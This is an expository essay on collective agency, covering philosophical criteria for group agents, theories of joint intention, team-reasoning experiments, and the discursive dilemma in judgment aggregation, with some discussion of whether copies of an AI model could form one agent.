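# Degrees of collective agency in groups of people and AI agents

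## What it means for a group to be one agent

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act as a single agent, with goals and a picture of its surroundings that belong to the group as a whole. People often ascribe it to groups, as when they say that a company is pursuing a new strategy or that a country wants better terms from its neighbor. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued over which groups deserve such descriptions. AI researchers have joined them, partly because they worry that many simple AI agents might, without anyone intending it, form one larger agent with goals that none of them has separately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from this worry. An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, so two instances of one model are two agents.

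Four examples of groups are shoppers filling a mall on a Saturday; two people carrying a table up a flight of stairs; a company with a board, a budget and four thousand employees; and a hundred copies of one AI model, each given the same task.

The shoppers are a mere collection. Each has errands to run, and an observer has to predict each person's behavior separately. As the mall fills up, they begin to adjust to one another, keeping to one side and forming queues. They become a coordinated crowd, which has a visible pattern but no common purpose. The two people with the table are a team. They share a goal, and each does part of the work because the other is doing the rest. Philosophers call the attitude that joins them a shared or joint intention. The company is a group agent, meaning a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent. It can sign a lease, drop a product line and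 outlive all its founders.

Where the hundred copies fall among these depends largely on how someone has connected them. If they are isolated from one another, they are a collection, though an unusually uniform one. If they share a folder in which each copy sees the others' edits and works around them, they are more like the crowd. If they divide the task among themselves, they are a team, and if they also have a standing procedure for choosing goals, settling disagreements and replacing a copy that fails, they start to resemble the company.

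### A robot that rights fallen objects

In very general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes this more specific in *Five elements of group agency* (2023) with the example of a robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table top upright. The robot keeps scanning the table for a glass, cup or bottle lying on its side, and when it finds one, it rolls over, grasps it and levers it up. It can do this for objects of different sizes and shapes at different distances. A sunflower also moves reliably toward an end, since it keeps facing the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because too little in its situation ever varies besides the angle of the light.

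An agent, then, is a system that has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and acts on that picture to reach its goals. Bad lighting may give the robot a false picture of where a bottle lies, or it may see the bottle correctly but knock it off the table. It is still an agent as long as it reliably sees and acts correctly in normal conditions.

Pettit then asks the same of groups. He considers strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child in danger in the water. They act together and succeed, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A corporation, church or club has what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans, which consists of procedures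 that determine how it will pursue its purposes when circumstances change. The rescuers have no such procedures, and neither do the table carriers. If the stairwell turns out to be too narrow, the carriers will no doubt think of something, but they will have to work it out on the spot.

### Three criteria

The simplest way to extend agency from individuals to groups builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on individuals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described a way of predicting behavior that he called the intentional stance. One can predict an alarm clock from its physics or, with much less effort, from its design. Where neither is practical, one can treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works on people almost all the time. It also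 works on a chess computer, which will leave your knight alone if taking it would lose it a rook. Dennett argues that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a system's behavior, the system has beliefs in the fullest sense. In *Interpreting Organizations*, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies the idea to organizations. She argues that they have a rational point of view from which they deliberate and for which they are accountable.

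On this interpretive criterion, a group is an agent if treating it as one best predicts its behavior. The criterion requires the best prediction because anything can be described as an agent. Even a stone can be described as wanting to lie still. Jørgensen and colleagues, who have built a formal test on the criterion, point out that every variable in a model counts as a perfect maximizer of a goal that assigns the same value to all outcomes, a description that avoids false predictions only by predicting nothing informative.

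Pettit and the philosopher Christian List look at how the group works inside. As Gehring and Marx (2023), in *Group Actors*, summarize their theory, an agent needs states that depict how things are, states that specify how it would have them be, and a capacity to act on the two together. A group has these when its organization gives it a system of beliefs and desires distinct from those of its members. Consumers in a market fall short, since they respond to one another without acting together. The beach rescuers do act together, but one can reduce their beliefs and desires at once to those of the particular people in the chain. Pettit adds a condition for human groups: the members must knowingly go along with the parts that the organization gives them. They need not do so freely. A worker who takes the job because the alternative is starvation still helps to make up the company. (Whether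 the resulting agent is real in its own right or a shorthand for its members is a further dispute.)

Enactive theorists, who ground the study of mind in biology, start from the living cell, which produces the boundary that keeps its chemistry going. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, adopt three conditions from this tradition. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings, it must be the main driver of its interactions with them, and its goals must arise from its own need to go on existing. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions, but a flock of birds does not. Simulated birds produce convincing flocks by following three rules (avoid collisions, match your neighbors' velocity, stay near the center), and such a flock may well form itself and move itself. But it exists only while the birds follow the rules, with no intermediate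 state in which it is in trouble and could correct itself. Colonies of ants and bees are better candidates. Chemical markers separate one colony from the next, the insects cannot survive alone, and they respond to changes in the nest's temperature and food stocks in ways that bring both back within safe limits.

*What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) applies the enactive approach to human groups with a less demanding test. The group's processes must sustain one another, and each must run down if the others stop. A university passes this test because teaching depends on enrollment, enrollment on administration, administration on money, and money on teaching.

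### Where they disagree

Nobody counts the shoppers as one agent, and the company qualifies under nearly every definition. Only Stapleton and Froese's strict conditions would still require showing that the company's goals come from its own needs and not from its owners'.

Accounts of group agency disagree about whether two people carrying a table upstairs are an agent. For ten minutes, "the pair wants the table upstairs" predicts almost everything they do, so on the interpretive criterion they are an agent, briefly and within narrow limits. For List and Pettit they are not. Under Lewis-Martin's test, a couple painting their house are not a group agent, because if one of them is injured the other can go on painting, but the human chain at the beach is, because it breaks if someone in the middle gives way. The table carriers are like the chain, so by this reasoning they are a group agent until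 they put the table down. Lewis-Martin accepts that group agents can be this short-lived and objects that List and Pettit's demand for persistence is arbitrary, since different agents have different timescales. The objection is fair about duration, but it does not answer Pettit's later argument, which allows that a group agent may not last long enough to change its mind even once. Pettit requires that there be an answer to how it *would* adjust.

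The interpretive criterion requires that a single description of beliefs and desires predict what the hundred copies do as a unit. Because they run the same model, one description may predict each copy individually, but that is not enough to make them one agent. Suppose the task is to repair a program with a hundred faults. A single agent that could work on a hundred faults at once would spread its effort across them, while a hundred copies that reason alike and cannot see one another may all start on the same fault.

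*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the problem with the example of an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to optimize a network, and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. This can be hard to apply because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. The count may also depend on what is copied. Someone may copy only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the weights and its standing instructions, or both of these and the entire conversation so far. The copies start with the same understanding of their situation only in the last case.

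On List and Pettit's account, a common origin would not make the copies one agent, and they would still need procedures like the company's. On the enactive view, the copies are not agents either individually or as a group. Stapleton and Froese reached this conclusion about software agents because outside observers draw their boundaries and designers supply their goals. They wrote before large language models existed, but Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that enactive theorists reached the same conclusion about language models in 2025. Even if they are right, a system can pursue a goal very effectively wherever the goal came from, so the interpretive criterion is more useful for predicting what the hundred copies will do.

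### Why agency comes in degrees

Agency is a matter of degree because treating something as an agent can predict its behavior more or less well. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether the systems they build will "be agents" and instead ask how much it helps to treat them as agents. A group's degree of collective agency is then how well treating it as one agent explains and predicts its behavior.

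A group is more of an agent if its decisions are consistent over time. If a committee refuses in February what it grants in March, with nothing changed in between, we can't predict its next decision from a single set of goals. Gehring and Marx cite the committees that manage United Nations sanctions, which seem to follow precedent fairly steadily despite hostile political conditions. A group is also more of an agent if it can cope with a wider range of situations. People carrying a table together can cope with a staircase, but a company can cope with strikes, lawsuits and falling prices, so we can say what the company would do in many more circumstances.

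Another criterion is independence from any one member. Lewis-Martin observes that nothing fundamental changed for Apple when Steve Jobs died. Different sets of states can form the majority for the same Security Council resolution, and replacing an ambassador may not change the outcome. At the other extreme, a firm that does whatever its founder wants can be predicted very well just by knowing what the founder wants, so describing it as a group adds nothing.

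Gehring and Marx propose to characterize collective agency by a group's autonomy and the resources it controls. They take the second element from the sociologist James Coleman, who held that a group becomes an actor by pooling resources and adopting rules for their use. Several parties that each spend money on removing the same environmental hazard do not create a new actor, but they would create one if they paid the same sums into a common fund and decided jointly how to spend it. Each would then lose the right to spend its share alone. Coleman's scheme applies even to two friends who set aside time to spend together.

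Resources, however, seem to differ from the other factors. Consistency, range and independence all affect how well a single set of goals and beliefs predicts what a group does, while resources mostly affect how much the group's agency matters to the rest of the world. A village choir with hardly any money but a long memory and firm habits may be far more of an agent than an index fund that holds billions and responds to almost nothing except the index.

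### Intelligence, consciousness and legal standing

A group agent doesn't have to be intelligent. Pettit's robot is an agent even though it has very little intelligence, while a hundred brilliant AI agents that ignore one another have no more collective agency than the shoppers.

Consciousness is more contentious. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie recounts, holds that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so groups have them merely "as if." Someone who accepts this can still use the interpretive criterion, since attributing an intention to a company can help predict its behavior just as well if the intention is only "as if." Lewis-Martin separates agency from mind altogether, citing plants and amoebae, which pursue their own survival but, on most views, have no beliefs.

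Legal personhood is a status that lets its holder bear rights and duties. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions. A newborn has legal personhood but not legal agency. Some legal systems have given personhood to natural features, which have no goals. Drug cartels, by contrast, are organized groups that have goals but no legal recognition.

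### A payoff table for two

Game theory has terms for describing when several agents behave as one. In the example of the two people on the stairs, each can either lift with full strength or slack and let the other take most of the weight. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the first carrier, and the second number is its value to the second carrier.

| | Second lifts | Second slacks |
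|---|---|---|
| **First lifts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First slacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from the carriers' *utility functions*. A utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, and the agent acts as if it were maximizing that number. Here, each carrier most wants the table to be moved through the other's effort and least wants to strain alone.

If the second carrier lifts, the first gets 3 by lifting and 4 by slacking. If the second slacks, the first gets 0 by lifting and 1 by slacking. Slacking is therefore the first carrier's *best response* to either choice, and the same holds for the second. The only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own, is for both to slack.

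Yet both would prefer the top left cell. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Both lifting meets this standard, because any move away from 3, 3 leaves at least one of them worse off. The two lopsided outcomes also meet it, so a Pareto optimal outcome need not be fair. Only the equilibrium fails. A *social dilemma* is a situation like this one, in which each member gains by not cooperating though all would be better off if all cooperated. This one has the payoff structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Real people do better than the theory predicts. Gehring and Marx note that cooperation is surprisingly common in experiments, even when the players meet only once.

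If the pair is instead one agent that controls both bodies and wants the largest total, it lifts with both, because the total is 6 if both lift, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Two separate agents with these utility functions would slack, so an observer on the stairs can tell which description fits by watching whether the carriers lift. The observer still could not say exactly what the single agent wants, because an agent that cared only about whichever carrier was worse off would also lift with both.

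## How individuals come to act together

Two people carrying a table are lifting together in a way that two strangers lifting boxes side by side are not, even if their arms move in the same way. John Searle drew this contrast with two scenes in a park, which Ludwig (2007) quotes in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. In the first, people sitting on the grass each run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, regardless of what the others do. In the second, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, because the choreographer wants them to converge on the shelter.

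Picnickers running for shelter from the rain and dancers performing the same movements might look the same on film, so Searle concluded that the two scenes differ in what the participants intend. Their behavior would differ too if circumstances changed. If the rain stopped halfway, the picnickers would probably go back to the grass, while the dancers would finish the piece. An observer who knows the dancers' one goal can predict what they will do in a range of circumstances, but predicting what the picnickers will do requires knowing what each of them wants.

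The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that when people act together, as the dancers do, each member of the group intends to do their own part, believes that the joint action can succeed, and believes that the members mutually believe this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts Searle's counterexample of a graduating class at a business school. Its members have all read Adam Smith on the invisible hand, and each intends to do their part in helping humanity by pursuing selfish interests. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but like the picnickers, they are not acting together.

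Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert disagree about what is missing. Suppose two people, Ruth and Sam, are painting a house.

### We-intentions

In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010, first published in 1990), Searle argues that collective intention is primitive, meaning that it cannot be analyzed into individual intentions. When Ruth and Sam paint a house together, each has an intention of the form "we are painting the house" and a more ordinary one that depends on it, such as "I am doing the window frames as part of our painting the house." Because Searle rejects group minds, he holds that the we-intention exists separately in Ruth's head and in Sam's.

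He uses two cooks making hollandaise sauce to show why the ordinary intentions are not enough. One stirs while the other pours, but each might merely be taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing. Likewise, Ruth might be doing the window frames only because she has noticed somebody doing the walls.

Since the we-intention is in her head alone, Ruth can have it even if she is wrong about Sam. Someone may think "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only stretching their calves before a run. Searle accepts this and insists that what a person intends cannot depend on whether they are right about the world. That seems reasonable, but one can object that he has described Ruth's state of mind and left out her relation to Sam. If Ruth and Sam cannot agree on how to paint the house, and neither gives any weight to what the other intends, they do not share an intention even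 if both think "we are painting." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle does not say what else they need.

Ludwig, who also rejects group minds, doubts that acting together requires a special kind of intention. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it or that we sang it together, and on Ludwig's analysis, singing it together requires only a single event with more than one agent. People can intend such an event using the concepts they already use when acting alone. Searle objects that proposals of this type are circular. If an analysis says that Ruth intends "to do my part in our shared activity," it already uses the notion of shared activity that it was supposed to explain. Ludwig's analysis avoids this objection only if the idea of one event with several agents does not itself depend on that notion.

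### Meshing plans

Bratman also tries to build joint action out of ordinary intentions, but he focuses on how different people's intentions connect. On his account, Ruth and Sam share an intention to paint the house if three conditions hold. Each intends that they paint it. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together. And all of this is common knowledge between them.

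The plans can differ, but it must be possible to carry them all out. If Ruth plans to paint the whole house green and Sam plans to paint it all purple, they do not yet share an intention. Nor is it enough for their plans to fit by luck, because they might conflict as soon as circumstances changed, so Bratman requires that Ruth and Sam intend their plans to mesh. Their reasons can differ completely. Ruth may want to sell the house while Sam enjoys the work, just as politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

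This helps explain why a pair can be predictable as a unit. Ruth keeps her plans consistent with Sam's, much as she keeps her own plans for Saturday consistent with her plans for Sunday. If rain rules out the outside walls, they will look for a new arrangement that suits them both.

The philosopher David Velleman objected that to intend something is to settle that it will happen. Ruth can settle that she will paint, but she can't settle that she and Sam will paint if he has a say, and if he has no say, the activity isn't shared. Bratman replied that people can intend things they don't fully control, as long as they can reasonably predict the part they don't control. Someone can intend to work on their tan this afternoon if they have good reason to expect sun. Likewise, Ruth can intend that she and Sam paint the house if she has good reason to think that he intends it too.

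Predicting that Sam will turn up does not make his action involuntary, and Ruth's confidence may rest precisely on his having decided to come. Velleman's own solution is for each to intend to paint on condition that the other intends to as well. But two such conditional intentions may not settle whether they paint, since both are also consistent with neither of them painting.

### Joint commitment

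Suppose that on the second day Sam puts down his brush and goes home without a word. Ruth would feel entitled to complain. For Gilbert, that entitlement is essential to acting together. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are out walking together. If Jack walks so fast that Sue cannot keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, as she would not be with a stranger who happened to be going the same way.

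On Gilbert's account, Ruth and Sam become jointly committed once each has openly expressed readiness to commit, and after that neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert (2022) argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that joint commitment explains four features of acting together: the parties have obligations to each other, they need each other's agreement to leave early, the collective goal is enough to motivate them, and they may have personal goals that conflict with it. For example, Sam may privately prefer the house as it was.

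Many philosophers find this too strong. They think Sam can decide by himself to stop painting, at least if he tells Ruth. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he derives these from the ordinary moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created. In his example, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together, but the plunderer can have no obligation to search harder for loot.

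Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have an obligation, though not a moral one. He owes it to his partner in particular, and such obligations exist even when one partner has coerced the other into joining. Her reply fits the way accomplices reproach each other, but it makes the obligation harder to explain. She treats joint commitment as primitive, and a skeptic can say the term merely redescribes the obligations. Critics have also called her account circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together.

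### Team reasoning

Game theorists found a similar problem in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Second chooses High | Second chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ordinary best-response reasoning does not single out High, even though High looks like the obvious choice and this game lacks the temptation to slack that the stairs example had. Suppose the first player thinks the second will choose High with probability *p*. High is then worth 10*p* on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better if *p* is greater than 1/11. That threshold is low, but nothing in the theory establishes that *p* exceeds it, because what the second player will do depends on what she expects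 the first to do, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on without end. Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low, since a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. The players are stuck in much the same way as two painters who will each start if the other does.

In the theory of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold helped develop, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" She compares the combinations of choices by how good they are for the pair, finds the best one, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the four combinations give the pair totals of 20, 2, 0 and 0, so she chooses High without having to estimate *p*. In Bacharach's version, she can replace the totals with any ranking that treats the players alike and improves whenever either of them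 gets more.

The same procedure would lead both table carriers to lift. It would override best-response reasoning, by which each would slack, whereas in Hi-Lo it settles a choice that best-response reasoning leaves open. Proponents of the procedure generally hold that people reason this way only when they identify with the group.

Team reasoning may also help with the circularity that Searle complained of. Ruth's intention to do the window frames could be a joint one because she formed it by working out the best plan for the two of them and taking her share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether an intention formed this way carries enough commitment to the whole activity.

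### Testing team reasoning against its rivals

Almost everyone who plays a simple Hi-Lo game chooses High, but this is weak evidence for team reasoning. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people assume that others reason less deeply than they do, and in its usual version the least sophisticated players choose at random. With a partner who chooses at random, High is worth 5 on average and Low 0.5, so this theory also predicts High.

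In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) used a riskier game to distinguish between the two theories. In Amsterdam, 44 participants each chose a whole number from 1 to 10. If two partners chose the same number, each won that amount; otherwise, each lost the larger of the two numbers. A pair does best when both choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 gives the smallest average loss, 5.2. Of the participants, 64% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3.

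The same people also played knowing that a computer was choosing their partner's number at random, and then only 6 of the 44 chose 10. Evidently most had not been treating their human partners' choices as random. They did not respond well to randomness, since their most common choice with the computer was 1, which does worse on average than 2. But even if everyone who chose 1, 2 or 3 with a human partner was trying to respond to randomness, they made up only 16% of participants.

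Bardsley and Ule ran three more games with 90 new participants to check whether 10 had simply stood out as a number. The best number for the pair was now 7, 8 or 5, and finding it took some arithmetic. In the hardest game, participants had to work out which power of 9 equals 59,049. Between 46% and 50% still chose the best number in each game. Some of the rest seem to have hedged. Of the 35 people who chose differently with a human partner than with a computer set to pick the best number, 26 chose a lower number with the human.

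Other experiments have given the theory only mixed support. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, reported one experiment that strongly supported team reasoning and another that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, then looked for what explains the difference. They had 126 students in Trento play 18 games, choosing one of three circles each time and earning money only if their partner chose the same one. In one game, two circles paid each player 10 and the third paid each 9. The players had no good way to agree on which 10 to choose, so if both aimed for a 10, they would match about half the time and earn about 5 each on average. The pair therefore does best by choosing the 9, but a player who assumes their partner chooses at random will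 pick a 10.

The share of students who made the best choice for the pair ranged from 1.6% to 96.8% across the games. They made it more often when it paid both players equally, and less often when both alternatives would have paid both players more if they had coordinated on one. In two games where every option paid the players unequally, 69.0% made the best choice for the pair when it was the least unequal option, and 19.8% when it was the most unequal. Most students' choices fitted team reasoning in some games and its rival in others. Whether people think as a team therefore seems to depend a good deal on the situation as well as on the person.

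In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) examined whether team reasoning also depends on identifying with the group. They tried to create a sense of "we" in some of their 632 online participants by having them count words such as "our" in a text, giving them partners with the same nationality and political preference, and entering each pair in a shared lottery. These steps did not have the expected effect. Participants who felt closer to their partners did make more choices that fitted team reasoning, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation in those choices.

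A follow-up laboratory study paired people with either a friend or a stranger. Surprisingly, an exploratory analysis classed 46.4% of those playing with strangers as following a team-reasoning strategy, against 20.6% of those playing with friends. The friends' choices tracked what they expected their partners to do. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends may have relied on their knowledge of each other to predict their partners' choices, so they had less need to ask what "we" should do.

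### Whether AI agents could meet these conditions

Philosophers of joint action have written almost entirely about people. Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* mentions in passing that a computer might be able to form an intention and act on it. But Ludwig and Searle hold that a mental state must either be conscious or dispose its owner to conscious states, so on their view AI agents without consciousness could not have we-intentions.

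A program can at least make the choice that team reasoning recommends. Bardsley and Ule's computer did so whenever it picked the number with the highest joint earnings. But it needed no sense of belonging to a team, and the experimenters had fixed the game in advance. A separate question is whether messages between AI agents could amount to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

A group agent might not need joint intentions. Shussett notes that List and Pettit allow for this in certain circumstances. A group with its own decision procedures can pursue aims that some members ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student cares only about a career and a mortgage, but the research still serves the country's goal. An AI agent that does its assigned task without interest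 in the larger plan could contribute to a group agent in the same way.

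## How members' judgments become a group's judgment

A group that pursues aims through its own procedures needs a way to turn its members' beliefs into a position it can act on. Majority voting can produce a contradictory position even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes up one of their cases, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). Suppose Judge Adams accepts both P and Q, Judge Baker accepts only P, and Judge Clark accepts only Q.

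| | Valid contract (P) | Breach (Q) | Liable (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adams** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Baker** | yes | no | no |
| **Clark** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge has reasoned correctly. Yet if the court votes on all three questions, it finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because one pair of judges accepts P, a different pair accepts Q, and only Adams accepts both.

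Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise wherever a group has to answer connected questions. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should make this sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so two of the three accept each premise, but all three reject the sacrifice.

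The votes can take place months apart. If a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending, it has more or less committed itself to cutting other spending, whatever a majority of its members would say in September. A party that followed the majority each time could easily end up with a program that doesn't fit any single set of goals and beliefs.

### The impossibility theorem

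List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. They consider a group of two or more people who judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial "not both P and Q." The group wants an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns the members' judgments into one judgment for the group on each proposition. The rule should meet four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions that the members might hold, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
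- *Anonymity*: all members count equally. If Baker and Clark swapped all their opinions, the court would reach the same result.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: for each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its denial and never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts.

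No rule meets all four. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. In the court, P has two supporters and so does Q. "Not both P and Q" also has two, Baker and Clark. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. It cannot accept them all, because they cannot all be true. If it rejects them all, then by rejecting "not both P and Q" it must accept "P and Q," which implies P, a proposition it has rejected.

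Universal domain requires the rule to handle these judges' opinions. One can extend the proof to any larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both P and Q and the other accepts neither, so each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter. With an even number, the members can split equally between "P and Q" and its denial, and the group would then have to accept both or reject both.

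The proof doesn't depend on how many votes a proposition needs, so it also applies to two-thirds and unanimity rules. List and Pettit consider systematicity the most controversial of the conditions they place on a group's rule for combining judgments. They also compare their result with the economist Kenneth Arrow's more famous theorem about combining preferences.

### Ways out

A group can avoid the theorem's result only by giving up at least one condition, and List and Pettit think real groups do this routinely.

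Some groups in effect give up universal domain, because their members' opinions are similar enough in structure. Suppose that an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Adams, Baker and Clark cannot form such a line. But if discussion persuaded Clark to agree with Baker that there had been no breach, Baker would stand in the middle, and the court would find a valid contract, no breach and no liability.

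A court could also give up anonymity by letting one judge decide, or give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority. With three questions, a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than two thirds of its members support. In a court of three, this requires unanimity. These judges are not unanimous on any question, so the court would have no findings.

Other procedures treat some questions differently from others and so give up systematicity. The table shows the findings these procedures would produce if the three judges voted honestly.

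| Procedure | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | undecided | undecided | no |
| Vote on contract, then liability | yes | no | no |
| Vote on breach, then liability | no | yes | no |

Under the *premise-based procedure*, the court votes separately on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach. It then finds the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges reject that conclusion. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the court votes only on liability. The defendant goes free, but the court cannot explain whether this is because there was no contract or no breach.

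In a *sequential procedure*, the group answers the questions in order, and earlier answers restrict later ones. If the court votes on the contract and then on liability, it accepts the contract and rejects liability. It then has to deny that there was a breach, though two judges believe there was one. If it votes on the breach and then on liability, it has to deny that there was a contract. The same honest opinions can lead to three different accounts of the case, and whoever sets the order chooses which account the court gives.

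Pettit favors a feedback procedure in which the judges vote on every question, see that the results conflict, and discuss what to change. A person who notices a contradiction in their own beliefs does something similar, but the court's verdict depends on which judge changes their mind. If Clark gives up the claim that there was a breach, the court finds a valid contract and no liability, but if Baker comes to accept that there was a breach, the court finds the defendant liable.

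### Which procedures reward dishonest votes

Suppose that Baker and Clark care mainly about the verdict and want the defendant found not liable. Under the premise-based procedure, their honest votes would make the defendant liable. Baker can prevent this by voting that there was no valid contract, so that only Adams votes for P. Clark can do the same by voting that there was no breach.

Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, call members like these *outcome-oriented*. They show that voting on the premises gives members no reason to misrepresent their opinions only if they are *reason-oriented*, meaning they care more about the group's judgments on the premises. Voting on the conclusion prevents such manipulation but leaves the premises undecided. If all members are outcome-oriented, the two procedures lead to the same judgments in equilibrium, so the defendant would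 go free under both.

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) describes how voting on the conclusion can also reward dishonesty, if the conclusion commits the group to certain premises. A finding of liability implies that the contract was valid, so if Baker cares most about having the court affirm the contract, Baker may vote for liability without believing in it. Clark has a similar opportunity if the court votes first on the contract and then on liability. If Clark votes honestly, the court will deny the breach that Clark believes in. Clark can get the court to accept the breach by voting dishonestly for liability.

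Feedback doesn't remove the problem. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that members who learn they didn't need to lie may stick to the lie in case their colleagues change their minds or are lying themselves. Changing the rule doesn't fix this in general either. Dietrich and List proved that a rule makes one member a dictator if it handles every combination of opinions, always produces rational judgments, never moves in the opposite direction to a change in votes, and cannot be manipulated.

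### From the theorem to group minds

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of their Own* draws on the dilemma to argue that some organizations have a mental life "starkly discontinuous" with that of their members. He and List later developed the argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

A group needs consistent judgments to act sensibly. The theorem shows that it cannot guarantee consistency if it treats all its members equally and settles every question in the same way, by their views on that question alone. It will therefore sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject, as the court does when it votes on the premises. If the employees voted on their premises, they would adopt a judgment that every one of them rejects. List and Pettit conclude that such a judgment belongs to the group, and that understanding it requires seeing the group as an agent that keeps its own beliefs consistent.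 This position is called realism about group agents.

They think a group consists only of its members and the way those members are organized. The autonomy they ascribe to it is "epistemological rather than ontological in character," meaning it concerns what an observer can understand. They compare the members to neurons. A person's behavior depends entirely on neurons, but nobody predicts what a friend will do by studying the friend's neurons.

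The theorem proves only that a group cannot treat its members and its questions equally and still be guaranteed to judge rationally whatever its members' opinions are. It doesn't establish how often members' opinions cause this problem, or that a group which solves it has a mind. Although the court's verdict doesn't follow from the judges' opinions about liability, anyone who knows that the court votes on the premises, and how each judge voted on the contract and the breach, can work out the verdict without attributing any beliefs to the court.

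Realists therefore need a further premise. *Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) reconstructs it as the claim that a group can be explained in terms of its members only if the rule satisfies systematicity. Groups that give up systematicity would then be irreducible. Alexander and Morley argue that the premise is false.

### Moen's case for useful fictions

Moen accepts the theorem but argues that individuals still control what the group decides, for example by setting the agenda. If Baker puts only the question of liability to a vote, the defendant goes free. If Baker puts all three questions on the agenda and has the court vote on the premises, the court finds the defendant liable. Either way, Moen explains the outcome by what Baker wanted the court to decide.

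The other judges have some control too, because they know the rule and can adjust their votes to it. If Baker and Clark care most about the verdict, the court finds the defendant not liable under both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedure. If each cares most about the premise they accept, the court finds the defendant liable under both. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, and that the procedure is only part of the environment they act in.

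List and Pettit agree with Moen that we should not attribute more of a mind to a system than we need to explain its behavior. Moen argues that, by this standard, group agents are fictions, though they can be useful. For example, "the court believes" is a convenient shorthand, and scholars of international relations learn something by modeling countries as if they had desires. Moen also accepts that it may be right to hold groups responsible for what they do.

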